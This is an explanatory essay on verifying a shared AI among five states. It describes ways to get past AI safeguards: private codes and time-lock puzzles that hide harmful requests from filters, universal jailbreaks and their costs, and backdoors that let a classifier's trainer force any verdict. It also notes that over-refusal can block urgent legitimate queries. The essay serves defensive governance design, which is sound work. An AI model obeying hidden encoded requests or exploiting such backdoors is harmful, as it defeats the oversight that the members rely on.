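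They also proved that if the user and the model may be using a private code, a filter that sees only the answer must block everything or nothing, because any innocent sentence could stand for a forbidden one. The proof assumes a model that can apply any code a user describes. The all-or-nothing result also fails for a filter that takes account of the question, as the members' classifier in the enclave does.

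### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Commercial filters have to be fast and cheap. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes them as making quick decisions after shallow analysis, while the model they guard may reason at length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

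The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, messages that the sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a set amount of computing. For example, squaring 2 five times, and keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 has a shortcut. Five squarings raise 2 to the 32nd power, but the remainders for powers of 2 repeat after (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps, so the 12th power also leaves 4. With numbers of realistic length and a great many squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but nobody knows how to speed up the repeated squaring, even with more computers. If such a puzzle contains a harmful request, a model with enough time can open it, but a filter with less time cannot distinguish the prompt from any other.

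Four assumptions limit what this means for the coalition:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter can put questions to the model but cannot look inside it.
- The model opens such puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues built one for the proof and admit that its behaviour is contrived.

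They defend the result by pointing to a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a kind of flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. They also prove stronger versions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no practical filter, even one more powerful than the model, can recognise the harmful prompts. For some model and some definition of harm, no practical filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if it computes for longer than the model. This second result applies to harm that is difficult to judge, as when a business plan quietly excludes certain customers.

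The members are in a better position than a commercial service on the second and third assumptions. Their machines are mostly idle, so a second copy of the large model could examine every exchange. Their enclave also holds the weights, so the filter can read the model's internal calculations. Neither step guarantees success, and Ball and colleagues ask who would vouch for a filter as capable as the model it guards. But both steps take the coalition outside the conditions of the theorem on weak prompt filters.

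### How well filters work in practice

Only tests, not these theorems, can show how often a good filter fails. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports on the filters that Anthropic built against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage uses numbers the model already calculates as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier.

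When the system ran alongside real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for its predecessor. At those rates the members would get 2.5 alarms a day instead of 19, though their traffic contains more sensitive questions than a public chatbot's, and these filters do not cover network attacks. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single approach that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. An earlier version without the internal signals held up less well. Experts outside the official test programme got past it with much effort and automated tools.

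Independent testers confirm that evasion is getting harder but remains possible. The British AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ran one set of attacks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. That sum may deter a lone amateur but is trivial for an intelligence service. FAR.AI also stresses that its results do not certify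 the models as secure, because they cover only the attacks it tried.

The members should therefore not promise each other that the AI will never answer a forbidden question. Amer and colleagues recommend that such a rule state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker. For example, experts from all five members could write 300 new forbidden questions every quarter. If the rule check stops all of them, the members can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such questions. The calculation is the same as for random checks of answers. However, a violator may think of questions unlike any the experts wrote.

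### A valid proof of a wrong answer

A proof of inference shows that the committed weights produced the answer. If the model has learned something false, A receives the falsehood with a valid proof. Building on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, Amer and colleagues show that no program can filter out every false statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers while passing every true one. Such a program is possible for statements that involve only addition.

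A can often check an answer without knowing anything about the model. If the AI lists weak points in the network, A's engineers can test whether an intruder could use each one. They have no such test for whether the list is complete, and the model may miss the worst flaw simply because it learned little about A's brand of equipment. A can reduce this risk by asking a second, unrelated model and comparing the lists.

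Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to deal with, because the members commit to the weights after training, along with anything the trainer has hidden in them. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a dishonest trainer can build a *backdoor* into a classifier it trains for another organisation. Anyone who knows the secret key, a particular way of slightly changing the input, can get any verdict they want.

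In the coalition, the classifier that checks queries for forbidden subjects is an obvious place for a backdoor. If D's research institute trained the classifier and built one in, D could make any of its queries pass, and the proof that the agreed classifier scored the query below the threshold would still be valid.

Tests before launch will catch careless faults more reliably than hidden ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that enclaves may soon let states confirm that the model they examine is the one in use. But they consider the science of testing models so young that many important properties may stay unverifiable even then.

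The members can instead make a backdoor useless to whoever built it. Each of the five could train its own classifier, and a query would pass only if all five classifiers passed it. D's key would then get a query past only one of them. False alarms would rise from 2.5 a day with one classifier, at a rate of 0.05 per cent, to as many as 12.5 with five. The members can probably afford to train the large model only once, so they would have to watch that training and examine the data.

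The facts that a member supplies may also be false. Suppose C attaches its catch figures, asks the AI whether its fishing fleet kept to a treaty quota, and shows B the favourable answer with a proof. B can be sure that the agreed model judged these figures, but C may have invented them. It helps if inspectors sign the figures when the boats land. The signed figures may still be false, but B knows who vouches for them and can visit the harbour.

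### After the answer arrives

Cryptography protects an answer until A's computer decrypts it for an official to read. The official can then remember it, retype it or pass it on. Suppose A asks about flaws in the software on its own servers, and B uses the same software. A could use the answer to repair its own servers or to attack B's. A may have asked with honest intentions and fallen out with B months later. The log proves that A received an answer but doesn't record what A did with it.

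Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find the same limit in agreements in which one state gives another AI knowledge or chips. The receiving state can hardly prove that it will not use them against the giver, and they expect tools for private verification to improve this only slightly in the next few years. Such agreements work only if the giver considers the risk of misuse tolerable. They rate agreements to pool resources for a common goal as verifiable today, since a joint institution can show its members how it uses their contributions. The shared AI belongs in this second group only until it delivers an answer. Each answer transfers knowledge to one state, and the others have to decide beforehand whether they can tolerate that.

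The members can lower that risk by limiting what the AI hands over. It could install a repair on A's servers without describing the flaw, although the repair itself would give A a hint of what was wrong. The members could also agree that the AI will report any serious flaw in common software to every member that uses it. If the enclave sent these reports in a weekly batch, and several members had asked about software that week, B could repair its servers without learning who had asked.

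A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, could help show that a leaked document came from the shared AI. It would not help if someone followed the AI's advice without publishing it. Ball and colleagues also note that no existing watermarking scheme provably survives every kind of editing.

### Other models and secret copies

The rules cover only queries to the shared AI, so D can put a refused question to a different model. In FAR.AI's test, an attack that worked across all the dangerous subjects cost $58 to develop against Grok 4.5, less than 0.5% of the estimate for the two best-protected models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends on the weakest model within reach. The forbidden list therefore withholds from the five members only what the shared AI can do and other available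 models cannot. That may be a great deal if the shared AI is one of the strongest models in the world, but very little if it is two years behind.

D could also secretly run a model of its own, or a copy of the shared model if it ever obtained the weights. The computers would be easy to hide, because a trillion-parameter model needs about 13 H100s, which fit into two ordinary GPU servers.

Research on verifying AI treaties has mostly looked for something larger. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement to work and that the cheaters are well-resourced states. They advise tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, while hidden buildings are hard to find and training can increasingly be spread over many sites. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing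 cameras.

Servers around the world could estimate a future chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip has to sign each reply with a key stored inside it, and a thief who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be anywhere. A host could also defeat an enclave by extracting its key.

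Once inspectors know where the chips are, each data centre can keep a register of what its chips did and show that too few hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart apply this mainly to large training runs. A secret copy is much harder to exclude because it needs so few chips. Suppose D declares 10,000 chips, which provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. A secret copy on 13 chips uses 312 chip-hours a day, or 0.13 per cent of the total. If the register leaves 1 per cent of the hours unexplained, seven secret copies could fit in them.

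Another of their more promising methods limits the data that can pass between groups of chips. It prevents large training runs but deliberately leaves enough capacity for a model to answer questions, so it would not affect a secret copy. They say that inspectors would have to know every place a model runs to control its use. They think keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre is more promising. The joint guards and the divided weight key serve that purpose in the coalition.

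Harack and colleagues make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Training spread over many small data centres works almost as well as training in one, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. They then rate how well states could verify different agreements:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
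|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a common goal | yes | yes |
| Give another state AI chips | yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | the same |
| Regulate computing in data centres | no | yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

The third row applies to a secret copy. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes one scheme that would make such rules verifiable. It needs special hardware in every data centre concerned and a separate, neutral data centre that all sides have inspected. The hardware makes commitments to whatever D's chips calculate. D later brings the data to the neutral data centre, where agreed code confirms that they match the commitments, tests them against the rules and releases only the result.

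He expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policy work. Scher and Thiergart also say most of the methods need years of development. Their exception is a secure processor beside each AI chip that compares the chip's memory with the declared work. They think one version could be ready in under two years and added to existing chips.

The states would have to invest heavily in this hardware and let foreign inspectors into their data centres, possibly including military ones. Five states that already share an AI may find it harder to agree on this access than on the money. Even then, the methods cover only chips that somebody has counted. Satellites and spies can reveal a large new power supply, but they could miss two servers in a ministry basement, which use no more electricity than a small office block.

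People are probably the better source of evidence about a secret copy, because it needs technicians to maintain it and officials to use it, and any of them may talk. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and both have a long history in other kinds of agreement. The members could guarantee asylum and a pension to anyone who reports a secret copy, which would cost very little compared with inspecting every data centre.

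### Who writes the test and who may change it

The tools enforce whatever program the members agreed on, including a bad one. If a majority can change the forbidden list, three members could vote openly, without colluding, to add undersea cables, a subject that only A asks about. Every proof would still be valid, but A would lose part of what it paid for. The members can prevent this by requiring a unanimous vote to add a subject, but then any one member can keep a genuine danger off the list.

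Deciding who may see the test is also difficult. All members can inspect the whole program, but Harack argues that the test material must sometimes stay secret. Questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and anyone who knows the test can prepare for it and follow the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. But a secret list can contain anything. If E writes it, E could include the names of A's submarines and learn from each alarm when A had asked about one. A sensible compromise is for the enclave to accept an entry only if reviewers from at least four members have read and signed it. Because the reviewers would know the list, they should have no part in writing their governments' queries.

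The test also needs regular updates. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers usually find ways round defences that used to work, so a classifier whose hash the members fixed in a treaty would become less effective every year. Choosing how many members must approve a new version involves the same tradeoff as choosing the threshold for the weight key, between allowing vetoes and letting three allies decide.

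The members could require fewer signatures to tighten the rules than to loosen them. Three signatures might be enough for an urgent change that makes the system refuse more queries, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless a fourth member confirmed it. Any change that allowed more queries, or let anyone read more of them, would need four signatures from the start. A hasty majority could then deny A some answers for a month but could not expose A's secrets.

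Refusing too much can be unsafe because, as Amer and colleagues stress, a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy. During an outbreak, A's health ministry may need to know within hours how a germ spreads, and the classifier may mistake the question for an attempt to make a weapon. The ministry should be able to appeal at once to a small panel on duty and choose whether to show the panel its query. The panel must have the information, time and authority to overrule the classifier. Amer and colleagues do not count a human who merely approves what the system proposes as responsible oversight.

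People also have to resolve disputes over past queries. The cryptography can give a court of arbitration D's exact question, the model's exact answer and proof that neither has changed. The judges have to decide whether D wanted to grow the germ for a vaccine or for a weapon, and experts may disagree about what the same 2,000 tokens show. The members can agree in advance who sits on the court, what evidence of a peaceful purpose a laboratory must show, and what penalty follows. If D rejects the verdict and leaves, the others can refuse its queries and replace the pieces of the keys, but D keeps every answer it has received.
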